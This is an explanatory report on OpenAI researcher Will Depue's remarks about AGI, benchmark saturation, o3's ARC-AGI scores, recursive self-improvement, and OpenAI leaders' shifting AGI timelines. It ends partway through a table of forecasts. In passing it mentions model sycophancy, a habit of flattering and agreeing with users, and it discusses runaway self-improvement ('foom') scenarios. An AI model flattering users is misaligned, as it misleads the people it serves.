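# Will Depue's claims about how near AGI is and the pace of AI progress

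## Who is Will Depue, and what has he said about AGI?

Will Depue (DePue in much of the press) is a researcher and engineer who worked at OpenAI. He joined in 2023, helped build the video generator Sora, moved on to training ChatGPT models, and in October 2025 started a small team to pursue superintelligence. He has since left. He also writes short, often joking posts on X, which people outside the company have read as an insider's hints about what the next models can do. His traceable statements don't include a year by which he expects AI to match or surpass people.

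### Terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far surpasses people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Depue uses both terms on his website without defining them, and other people define them differently or not at all. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Without a shared definition, people can disagree about whether the same model fulfills an earlier prediction of AGI.

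A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or ASI will arrive. It can be a single year, but careful forecasters tend to give probabilities for different years, such as 10% by one year and 50% by a later one.

Many timelines rely on scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), either in training or while the model works on an answer. Training has two main stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of data. Post-training refines it with feedback and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever scored well. Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks, or "evals," which are fixed sets of test tasks.

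The last term is recursive self-improvement (RSI). This is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

### His work at OpenAI

Depue joined OpenAI through its residency programme, according to a 2024 profile in Analytics India Magazine, *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora*. He had little formal training in AI. One of his earlier projects, WebGPT, runs small language models in a web browser. He writes on his website that he built it in under two weeks and knew nothing about how such models work when he started. The 2024 profile also mentioned a possible move to the robotics company 1X, but his website doesn't list a job there, and the next work it lists is on ChatGPT.

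He describes himself as a core contributor to Sora, OpenAI's first text-to-video model, and to its successor, Sora 2. The Next Web reported in *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* that OpenAI had scheduled the product to shut down on 26 April 2026 as part of cutting "side quests".

In post-training, he worked on GPT-5, several versions of 4o, and the "reasoning" models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. He says much of the difficulty was in improving raw intelligence, appeal to the median user, safety, and tool use all at once, because these goals conflict. He says users like emojis and, unfortunately, sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering people and agreeing with them. He was proudest of his work on OpenAI's response to sycophancy.

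This background makes his remarks much better evidence about the next few months than about when AI will overtake people at everything. Someone in post-training sees results before the public does, and sees how much each round of refinement improves a model. The longer-term timing depends on computing supply, money and research ideas that nobody has had yet.

After a break, Depue returned to OpenAI in October 2025. He now writes on his website that he has "departed from OpenAI after nearly 3 years at the company" and is taking another long break. The notice is undated, but it almost certainly describes a second, later exit, because it appears above the entry about the October 2025 team on a page that runs roughly from newest to oldest. Counting nearly three years from his start in 2023 puts that exit around the first half or middle of 2026, but this is a rough estimate because he may or may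 not have included his earlier break. Without a firmer date, it is unclear whether he was still an employee when he posted about RSI in June 2026.

### Remarks from 2025, before the superintelligence team

Some of Depue's posts are clearly jokes. In one about "eval saturation" (models scoring so close to a benchmark's maximum that it can no longer distinguish them), he also makes an argument about whether scaling was slowing down. His remarks in interviews and on his website are more straightforward.

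In April 2025, while he was working on reinforcement learning in post-training, Depue appeared on the technology talk show TBPN and described what he called the "Fiverr eval", after the website where freelancers sell small jobs such as logos and illustrations. The test is to go down the list of services and count how many a model could now do. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's Will Depue on the Ghibli explosion, the Fiverr eval* (2025) reports his answer that image generation models could do most of them.

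Taken literally, that can't be right, because Fiverr also sells programming, translation and voice recording, and an image model does none of those. The digest is a summary, so it may have dropped a qualification, and the claim is far more plausible if it covers only design and illustration. Either way, it is about what models could already do in April 2025. It is also rough, because "automatable" could mean that a buyer would accept the result or only that the model produces the right kind of thing.

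Unlike most benchmarks, the Fiverr eval uses tasks people already pay for. This is an advantage because a model can do well on an academic test and still be of little use to a customer. But Depue seems to have meant the eval as a way of thinking. The digest mentions no fixed sample of jobs, no buyers grading the work and no score, and without those nobody can rerun it a year later and measure the change.

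In the same interview, Depue admitted that OpenAI had underestimated demand for ChatGPT's new image generator, which users had flooded with requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. According to TBPN Digest, he explained that the team expected the generator to be popular but predicted too little traffic and set aside too few chips. The error was about demand, so it isn't direct evidence of how fast models improve. Still, people inside the company, with all the internal data, got a forecast about their own product badly wrong a few weeks ahead.

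In an entry on his website about post-training, Depue calls the amount of "low-hanging fruit" in that work "truly ridiculous" and writes that research is the main thing holding back product improvements. The passage is undated but mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It is an insider's account, and about the closest he comes to giving evidence on the speed of progress. If many easy improvements remained, models could keep getting better for a while without a new breakthrough, but he doesn't estimate how many were left, so it is unclear how long that could last.

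In the same entry, Depue responds to critics who had complained about how much o3 cost to run on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark, and it scored very well. Depue argues that progress comes from pushing for the best performance regardless of cost, and that efficiency follows. He cites GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were both very expensive when new, and says models as good would run on a laptop two years later. His argument supports only the claim that a high price at launch is a poor reason to dismiss a result, and does not show that performance at the frontier will keep rising.

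### The October 2025 bet on superintelligence

Depue's views drew the most attention when he returned and announced on X in October 2025 that he was starting a new team with Troy and Eric Luhman, who had worked with him on Sora. Telecom Live's *OpenAI engineer who worked on Sora AI model* quotes him as saying the team would pursue an "incredibly high-risk bet" with "a small, but significant, chance of leading to ASI". Business Insider's headline, as reproduced in Briefly's *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team*, described a star engineer setting out "to chase artificial superintelligence". Briefly's piece also quotes an invitation to researchers and engineers who wanted to work in "uncharted territory".

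The post was partly a job advertisement. It was also a forecast of a sort, but only of the chance that this one project leads to ASI, and Depue calls that chance small.

He gives no number, but if "small" meant 2%, he would expect 98 out of 100 projects like this one to fail. A headline about a star engineer trying to build superintelligence gives readers nearly the opposite impression.

The 2% also leaves open how likely ASI is overall. Write *p* for the chance that this project leads to ASI, and *q* for the chance that something else does if the project fails. The total chance of ASI is then

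*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

With *p* at 2%, the total is about 12% if *q* is 10% and about 90% if *q* is 90%. Someone could therefore have written Depue's post whether they thought ASI was unlikely or nearly certain. The post also has no year in it, so it doesn't give the chance of ASI by a certain date, as a timeline would.

Depue's apparent belief that his team might succeed implies, at most, that he saw a small chance of ASI soon by this route, which many people with quite long timelines would accept. He probably didn't think ASI within a few years was impossible, since teams inside companies don't run for fifty years and the project would otherwise have been an odd use of his time. But work "leading to" ASI could still come long before ASI itself, because a team could find a method in its first year that other people need another ten to turn into anything superhuman.

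In context, "significant" means something like "worth acting on", which depends on how much success would matter as well as how likely it is. If success means superintelligence, a researcher might think a 2% chance, or even 0.2%, well worth a few years of work. The case is stronger for a company, which can run many projects at once. A lab with twenty independent projects, each with a 2% chance of success, would have about a one in three chance that at least one succeeded. Real projects at one lab share ideas, staff and computing power, so they are not independent and the true figure could be quite different. Still, the calculation shows why a lab might fund a team whose own founder expects it to fail.

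On his website, Depue words the sentence differently, saying the same bet has a "very small, but significant, chance" of leading to ASI. This version gives weaker support for describing him as a believer in imminent superintelligence. Little can be concluded from the difference, though, because he may have written both versions on the same day, and nothing indicates that he revised his view.

The outcome of the bet is unknown. The notice of his departure gives neither a result nor a reason for leaving. A founder leaving within about a year is mild evidence against a dramatic success, though people also leave projects that are going well.

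### The June 2026 posts on self-improvement

In June 2026, Depue wrote on X that he was surprised how little anyone had hesitated before building recursive self-improvement (RSI). He added that he was "not a foomer". This post is less well documented than the October announcement. The source is Digg, a site that links to popular posts, so apart from that quoted phrase, the gist is more reliable than the exact wording.

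A foomer is someone who expects "foom", a sudden runaway in which an AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to react. The word goes back to a long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought such a runaway likely and Hanson did not. They published the argument as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical of a "fast takeoff", but the introduction to his essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) describes belief in one as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

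Depue's surprise makes most sense in light of what companies were doing that spring. A month earlier, The Next Web (2026) had profiled Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that planned to work solely on the self-improvement loop. The established labs were already using AI in their own research. OpenAI had reported that its model GPT-5.5 developed a method that sped up text generation by more than 20%, and Google DeepMind had built AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes code in search of new algorithms. The article called it an open question whether any of this would produce runaway acceleration.

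In that setting, Depue's post implies that RSI was a practical project by mid-2026, and that it was serious enough to deserve some pause. People hesitate before things they think they can do, so the absence of hesitation would hardly have been worth a remark if Depue had thought AI was decades from contributing to AI research. He could have been surprised that people were rushing into something that would never work, but then he would more naturally have mocked their optimism.

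None of that commits him to predicting foom. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes a system that improves itself from one that also improves its ability to make improvements, so that each step yields more than the last. Even the second kind doesn't have to lead to foom. Foom would happen if one generation of AI took 12 months to build its successor and each successor worked twice as fast as the one before. The next generations would take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and any number of generations would fit within 24 months. But if no generation could take less than 3 months, because experiments need time to run and chips are scarce, the sequence would be 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, and so on. AI would then go through four generations a year instead of one, which would be extremely fast, but people would still have months to notice each step.

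Someone could sincerely say "not a foomer" while expecting the second pattern and thinking the world is about to change very quickly, or while expecting the loop to fizzle out after a modest speed-up. Depue doesn't say which he expects. His post comments on how other people were behaving, and he adds the disclaimer to keep readers from placing him in the extreme camp.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by comparison, has made a dated forecast. In his November 2026 essay on the automation of AI research, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His forecast has a threshold, a mechanism and a deadline, so people will be able to check it in 2031. Neither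 Depue's website nor the press coverage of him gives a year for AGI, though his feed may contain a stray joke that mentions one. Anyone who credits him with predicting AGI by a particular year has added the year themselves.

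## Has AI progress since borne out his claims about its pace?

In November 2024, Depue posted on X that "scaling has hit a wall and that wall is 100% eval saturation". Some copies credit only an OpenAI engineer, but another names him and includes a reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling him "an underrated tweeter", so the attribution is fairly safe. Read as a serious prediction, the joke means that AI would get full scores on the available tests before it stopped improving. Two years later that looks mostly right, although it was a poor description of AI in November 2024, and a full score on a test is weaker evidence of AGI than it sounds.

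### The argument over a wall

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, who write about AI hype, say the industry expected bigger models to keep getting better for the foreseeable future. Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg published three discouraging reports in quick succession.

The Information's report was about Orion, the model OpenAI was then developing. As Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* recounts, Altman had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had tried Orion said the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might not beat older models at coding. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had left to start a rival lab, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Obsolete adds that Sutskever's new lab had far less money than its competitors,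 which gave him a reason to promote the idea that scale no longer determined which lab would lead.

Altman answered on 14 November, "there is no wall". O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, also records the response from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. Marcus asked where GPT-5 was if he was wrong. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, from February 2025, he still treated the missing model as the clearest evidence for his view. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

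Much of this disagreement came from people talking about different things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the wall was real in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had (quoted in Willison, 2024). But labs had also found that they could continue scaling by adding computing power while a model worked on an answer. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* quotes a similar view from a conference that November, that training on internet data had "genuinely hit a wall" but AI progress hadn't. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the same conference that he saw no reason to expect any slowdown. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* took a middle position, arguing that scaling still worked technically, but that ordinary users were noticing less improvement and the labs had oversold what was coming.

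Depue's joke doesn't explain the reports he was responding to. If Orion was no better than older models at coding, full marks on old tests can't be the reason for those reports. Harder tests were also available. Models were scoring above 90% on the popular mathematics benchmarks, but the research group Epoch AI had just released FrontierMath, whose problems can take specialists hours or days, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them.

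The joke did much better as a forecast. On 20 December, about five weeks later, OpenAI announced o3, which solved 25% of FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had expected models to reach that score around the end of 2025, about a year later. OpenAI reached it by extending reinforcement learning and letting the model reason for longer, so Sutskever could have been right about pre-training and Altman right about progress.

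### What a full score means

A rise from 96% to 98% halves the errors, from four in a hundred to two, even though it looks small. Going from 98% to 99% halves them again and looks smaller still. At 100% there are no errors left, so a model ten times better would get the same score.

Random error makes scores hard to compare well before that. On a test with 100 questions, the typical random error in the gap between a model scoring 96% and one scoring 98% is about 2.4 points. That is larger than the gap itself, so nobody could say with confidence which model was better. With 10,000 questions, the error falls to about 0.24 points and the same gap is clear.

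Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a measurement. They took the scores of the top five models on a benchmark and compared the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the random error to expect in that gap:

error = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ]

saturation index = exp[ −((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / error)² ]

Here *n* is the number of questions. The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had saturated.

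The count is less certain than it looks because it depends on the formula used for random error. The usual formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. When they switched to the usual formula, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five.

The index also measures whether a benchmark can separate models, rather than whether they have mastered the task, so five models tied at 20% would still score 1. Akhtar and colleagues say that such a benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. Saturation suggests that models have learned the task only when they tie because they get everything right, which is the case Depue describes with "100%".

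Even a full score on a benchmark shows only that a model can do that task. Benchmarks consist of questions that someone could write in advance and mark, and most jobs include a lot of work that isn't like that. Strange Loop Canon's *Is AI hitting a wall* argued during the same debate that models could look human-level on each task in an evaluation and still be far behind in real work, where they lost track of long chains of analysis. Models have improved enormously at long tasks since then, but a full score still doesn't show that a model is AGI, for the same reason.

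### o3 and ARC-AGI

When Altman and Depue were joking about walls, somebody asked them about ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles. Altman asked in reply whether the person believed, in their heart, that OpenAI had solved it. Depue had started working on the benchmark around October.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while GPT-4o scored 5%.

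On his website, Depue says that sceptics used the benchmark to argue that AGI wasn't coming, while almost everyone in OpenAI research dismissed it as trivially solvable. He opened an internal channel to get its public training puzzles into the reinforcement learning data. A colleague added them as plain text, and the score rose to about 45% almost immediately. They included the puzzles in the data for the main o3 run and more or less forgot about them. Later another colleague, Rhythm Garg, who was testing o3 with a very large amount of computing power per answer, sent him a chart showing about 75% and told him to keep it quiet. When training finished, the score was 88%, three points above what Depue calls the "AGI" score.

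ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published nearly the same numbers as Depue. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 75.7% and 87.5% on 100 unpublished puzzles. But both scores came from the same version of o3, and the higher one took 172 times as much computing power. Depue says the rise came when the model finished training. Both accounts could be true if an unfinished o3 happened to score 75% with maximum computing power, but he may also have combined two memories.

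Depue is also wrong that 45% was many times the best result anyone had at the time. It was many times the best result from general language models like GPT-4o, and OpenAI's achievement was to reach such a score with a general model. But ARC Prize says that simple brute-force search had reached as much as 50% years earlier, and that a large combination of competition entries could score 81%.

The 85% line was the score needed for the competition's grand prize, which also required a cheap, open-source solution. It wasn't a threshold for AGI either. ARC Prize said that passing the test doesn't amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

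OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. This was legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes the set for people to train on. But Garg said publicly after the announcement that the team hadn't been thinking about ARC when training o3, which is hard to reconcile with Depue's story of a dedicated channel.

The model OpenAI released in April 2025 is a partial check. OpenAI said it hadn't trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The lack of direct training doesn't account for the whole drop from 88%, because OpenAI had also tuned the new version for chat and gave it much less computing power per answer. Still, the version people could actually use scored far lower than the earlier one.

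Depue also denies that o3 cost $3,000 per puzzle. That figure seems to come from multiplying the cheaper setting's cost per puzzle by 172, which gives roughly $2,900. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize's current table, which uses the price of a later model, puts the expensive setting at $4,560 per puzzle on the unpublished set and $1,900 on the public one.

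These are all retail prices for a model that was not on sale, so Depue may well be right that OpenAI spent less. The amount of text is harder to dispute. On the expensive setting, o3 produced about 57 million tokens (word fragments) per puzzle. To match the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize paid people, o3 would have had to cost less than nine cents per million tokens.

The best warning against reading too much into the result came from Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. He wrote that people were "overindexing" on it, and pointed out that people in AI have often declared that some benchmark requires superintelligence, only to be underwhelmed by the model that beats it.

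### The newer ARC-AGI tests

ARC Prize responded to o3 by making harder puzzles. It released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after checking that at least two members of the public could solve each task. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to work out what counts as winning.

The table combines the o3 results with scores from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the foundation's ARC Prize results page.

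| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The original benchmark lasted about five years before o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six. This is very close to what Depue was joking about. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and three versions of Google's Gemini 4 have exactly the same score on ARC-AGI-1, which gives those five an index of 1 on Akhtar and colleagues' formula. On ARC-AGI-2 they range from 91.3% to 95.8% over 120 puzzles, and the index is about 0.83. (With the usual formula for random error it would be only 0.13, though the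 gap would still be within the range of chance.)

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so fast that some suspicion is reasonable. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By late July the record was 7.8%, according to The Decoder, and then Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%.

Part of the later rise came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that the next model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) points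 out that GPT-6.2's 100% also relied on an adapter.

The adapter seems fair, since a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Even the lower figure is over a hundred times what GPT-5.5 scored in the spring, so the adapter explains only some of the improvement.

These results also bear on Depue's claim that labs should push for top performance first because efficiency follows. In April 2025, the released o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.52 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that by November the best competition entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Unlike o3, that entry was built for the puzzles, so the comparison overstates the trend, but the direction matches his claim. Faisal writes that in the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% with open-source programs that can run offline.

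None of this settles whether AGI has arrived. In the o3 announcement, ARC Prize proposed that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 lasted only six months, which is short for a benchmark, but it showed that such tasks could still be invented, since it stumped every model at first. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two scores objects instead that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work but published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

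### Progress outside the puzzles

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, written because older exams had become too easy for models. The best model scored 8% in January 2025, according to the paper that introduced the exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic let the model use tools, which makes the comparison a little generous, but the gain is still far larger than anyone would have expected in 2024 if they took talk of a wall to mean that AI in general was about to stall.

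Progress has been faster in some areas than in others, though. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models, most of them with openly available weights. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They then checked whether newer models exceeded it. The ceiling hardly moved on four of the benchmarks, including tests of broad knowledge and graduate-level science, but it kept rising in mathematics.

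The contrast is greatest for models with 13 billion parameters, which are fairly small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best of these went from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems over the whole period, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge. They also checked whether leaked questions had inflated scores on a 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear evidence of it.

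A stable ceiling in this study is the limit for a fixed budget, and a lab can still raise it by spending more on pre-training, so the study is not evidence of a wall in AI progress. But it qualifies what Depue wrote about "low-hanging fruit" in post-training. There was a lot in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model, but much less in tests of knowledge.

Looking at AI research itself is a more direct way to measure the pace, and it matters for the self-improvement that Depue posted about in June 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came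 from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

OpenAI, Depue's former employer, reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

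Doubling in seven months is fast, but it doesn't mean that research will soon accelerate uncontrollably. Suppose agents took over a share *f* of all research work and did it instantly. The rest would still take as long as before, so research as a whole would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. At 46%, that is less than twice as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90%. The real effect of OpenAI's agents could be much smaller, since the short tasks that researchers choose to hand over are presumably easier than the ones they keep. But *f* is rising, and each additional percentage point increases the speed-up by more than the last. Going from 46% to 56% adds about 0.4 to the multiple, while going from 80% to 90% adds 5.

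Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the remaining share will fall as easily. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones, and they expect AI's effects to come only as fast as people and organizations change.

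Nearly all the evidence for Depue's claim comes from the verifiable side of that divide. ARC-AGI puzzles, exam questions and METR's well-specified tasks all have checkable answers, and a lab can train a model on anything it can check. This seriously limits what the scores imply about AGI. But the divide can't fully explain where models struggle, because OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of the code for serving models, which is fairly easy to test.

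## How do his statements compare with the timelines of OpenAI's leaders?

OpenAI's leaders have several times given dates for AGI or superintelligence. Depue has not given one in any traceable statement, and he has sounded much less sure than they have. But the leaders' dates are less informative than they seem, because the leaders have kept changing what they mean by AGI. The company's most useful forecast is a narrower one about when AI will be able to do AI research.

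### What the leaders have said

In his September 2024 blog essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and five thousand is June 2038. The forecast therefore covers about eight years, and because Altman only called it possible, it would not be proved wrong if superintelligence still hadn't arrived in 2039.

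Sam Altman told a Y Combinator show in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Around the same time, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less", according to Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had said that AGI could "elevate humanity", so Altman was probably talking about something more modest.

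In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME gives the traditional definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding definition because the system has to beat people rather than match them, though only at work with economic value. Altman's statement gives no date, and knowing how to build something doesn't establish how long it will take.

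GPT-5 came out that August and disappointed many people. Altman told CNBC that summer that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that dismissing the term was a way to avoid regulation. Altman's forecast did not change when he dropped the term. In June he had said that humanity was close to superintelligence (The Washington Times, 2025), and in September he predicted "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

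OpenAI was more specific that November, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). According to Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*, the company expected AI to make very small scientific discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028. This is a much better kind of forecast, because people can check for discoveries without first agreeing on what AGI is.

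Altman later said in a Forbes profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that a few days afterward he said he "meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". This is hard to reconcile with his January 2025 statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. If OpenAI still needs that many breakthroughs, it may know the general approach, but it doesn't yet know how to build AGI.

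In April 2026 Brockman said on the Big Technology Podcast that OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI. He reportedly put the company 70 to 80% of the way there and expected to arrive within a couple of years. It isn't clear what the percentage measures, though it is not a probability. As a crude check, if OpenAI had covered 70 to 80% of the distance at a steady pace since its founding in December 2015, it would have about two and a half to four and a half years left. Arriving within a couple of years would therefore require faster progress.

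By July, Altman was saying that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙玥's Chinese account of a podcast interview. He also admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its next models. The same month, he said the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people, had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who disagreed.

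TIME published its interviews with the company's leaders in August, in Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) quotes a passage in which Altman expected Astra, then unreleased, to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". He called this "a very AGI-like thing". This is another new test of AGI, and an odd one, because most people with jobs have never invented anything important. Days later, the Japanese technology site Ledge.ai reported in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) that Altman expected to have an internal system he could call AGI by the end of the year. This is the most precise date any of OpenAI's leaders has given for AGI.

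Then, in the first days of September, Altman told a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). Brockman launched Astra the same week and told reporters he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Press reports on his claim defined AGI differently. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) uses the older one about economically valuable work. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

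Brockman went from "70 to 80%" to "there" in five months, though he had expected it to take a couple of years. Either Astra was a much bigger step than he had foreseen, or he lowered the standard. Astra was a big step, so the first explanation is plausible, but nobody can tell how much of the change it accounts for because he never said what the missing 20 to 30% was.

Declaring AGI also had fewer contractual consequences than before. Goldman describes a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main backer, that would have restricted Microsoft's access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. Brockman said that by September 2026 no contract depended on the term.

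### The automated researcher

In October 2025, the month Depue announced his team, OpenAI set goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal and was still aiming for the researcher.

It is easier to check whether OpenAI has built an automated AI researcher than whether it has built AGI. AGI covers nearly all intellectual work, so a model can be excellent at law and poor at running a project, and people can disagree about how to weigh the two. AI research is one occupation, and OpenAI can give a model the same projects it gives its own researchers and compare the results. Outsiders could look at the company's hiring. A lab with a real automated researcher could run thousands of copies, so if OpenAI were still competing desperately for human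 researchers well after March 2028, that would be a good reason to doubt that it had one.

Still, there is no agreed standard for what counts as an "intern"-level AI. In October 2026, a month after OpenAI said it had reached that level, its agents were failing more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Companies usually expect a human intern to complete a project lasting weeks or months. So either OpenAI judged its agents too leniently or it set a lower standard than the word "intern" suggests.

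OpenAI's figures also allow a rough check on whether March 2028 is realistic. Success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, so the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months, from about 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that rate for another 17 months, the agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by the deadline. This estimate extrapolates from two data points, so it could easily be far off. It also covers only tasks that fit into an afternoon, and much of a researcher's value lies in deciding what to spend the next six months on. The target looks reachable on this evidence, but I wouldn't call it likely or unlikely.

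### Dates and confidence

The forecasts with some kind of deadline look like this as of early December 2026:

| Made in | By | Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence is possible | About 2030 to 2038 | Open |
| Late 2024 | Altman | AGI might arrive | 2025 | Missed, going by his later remarks |
| September 2025 | Altman | "Extraordinarily capable models" | 2030 | Arguably met already |
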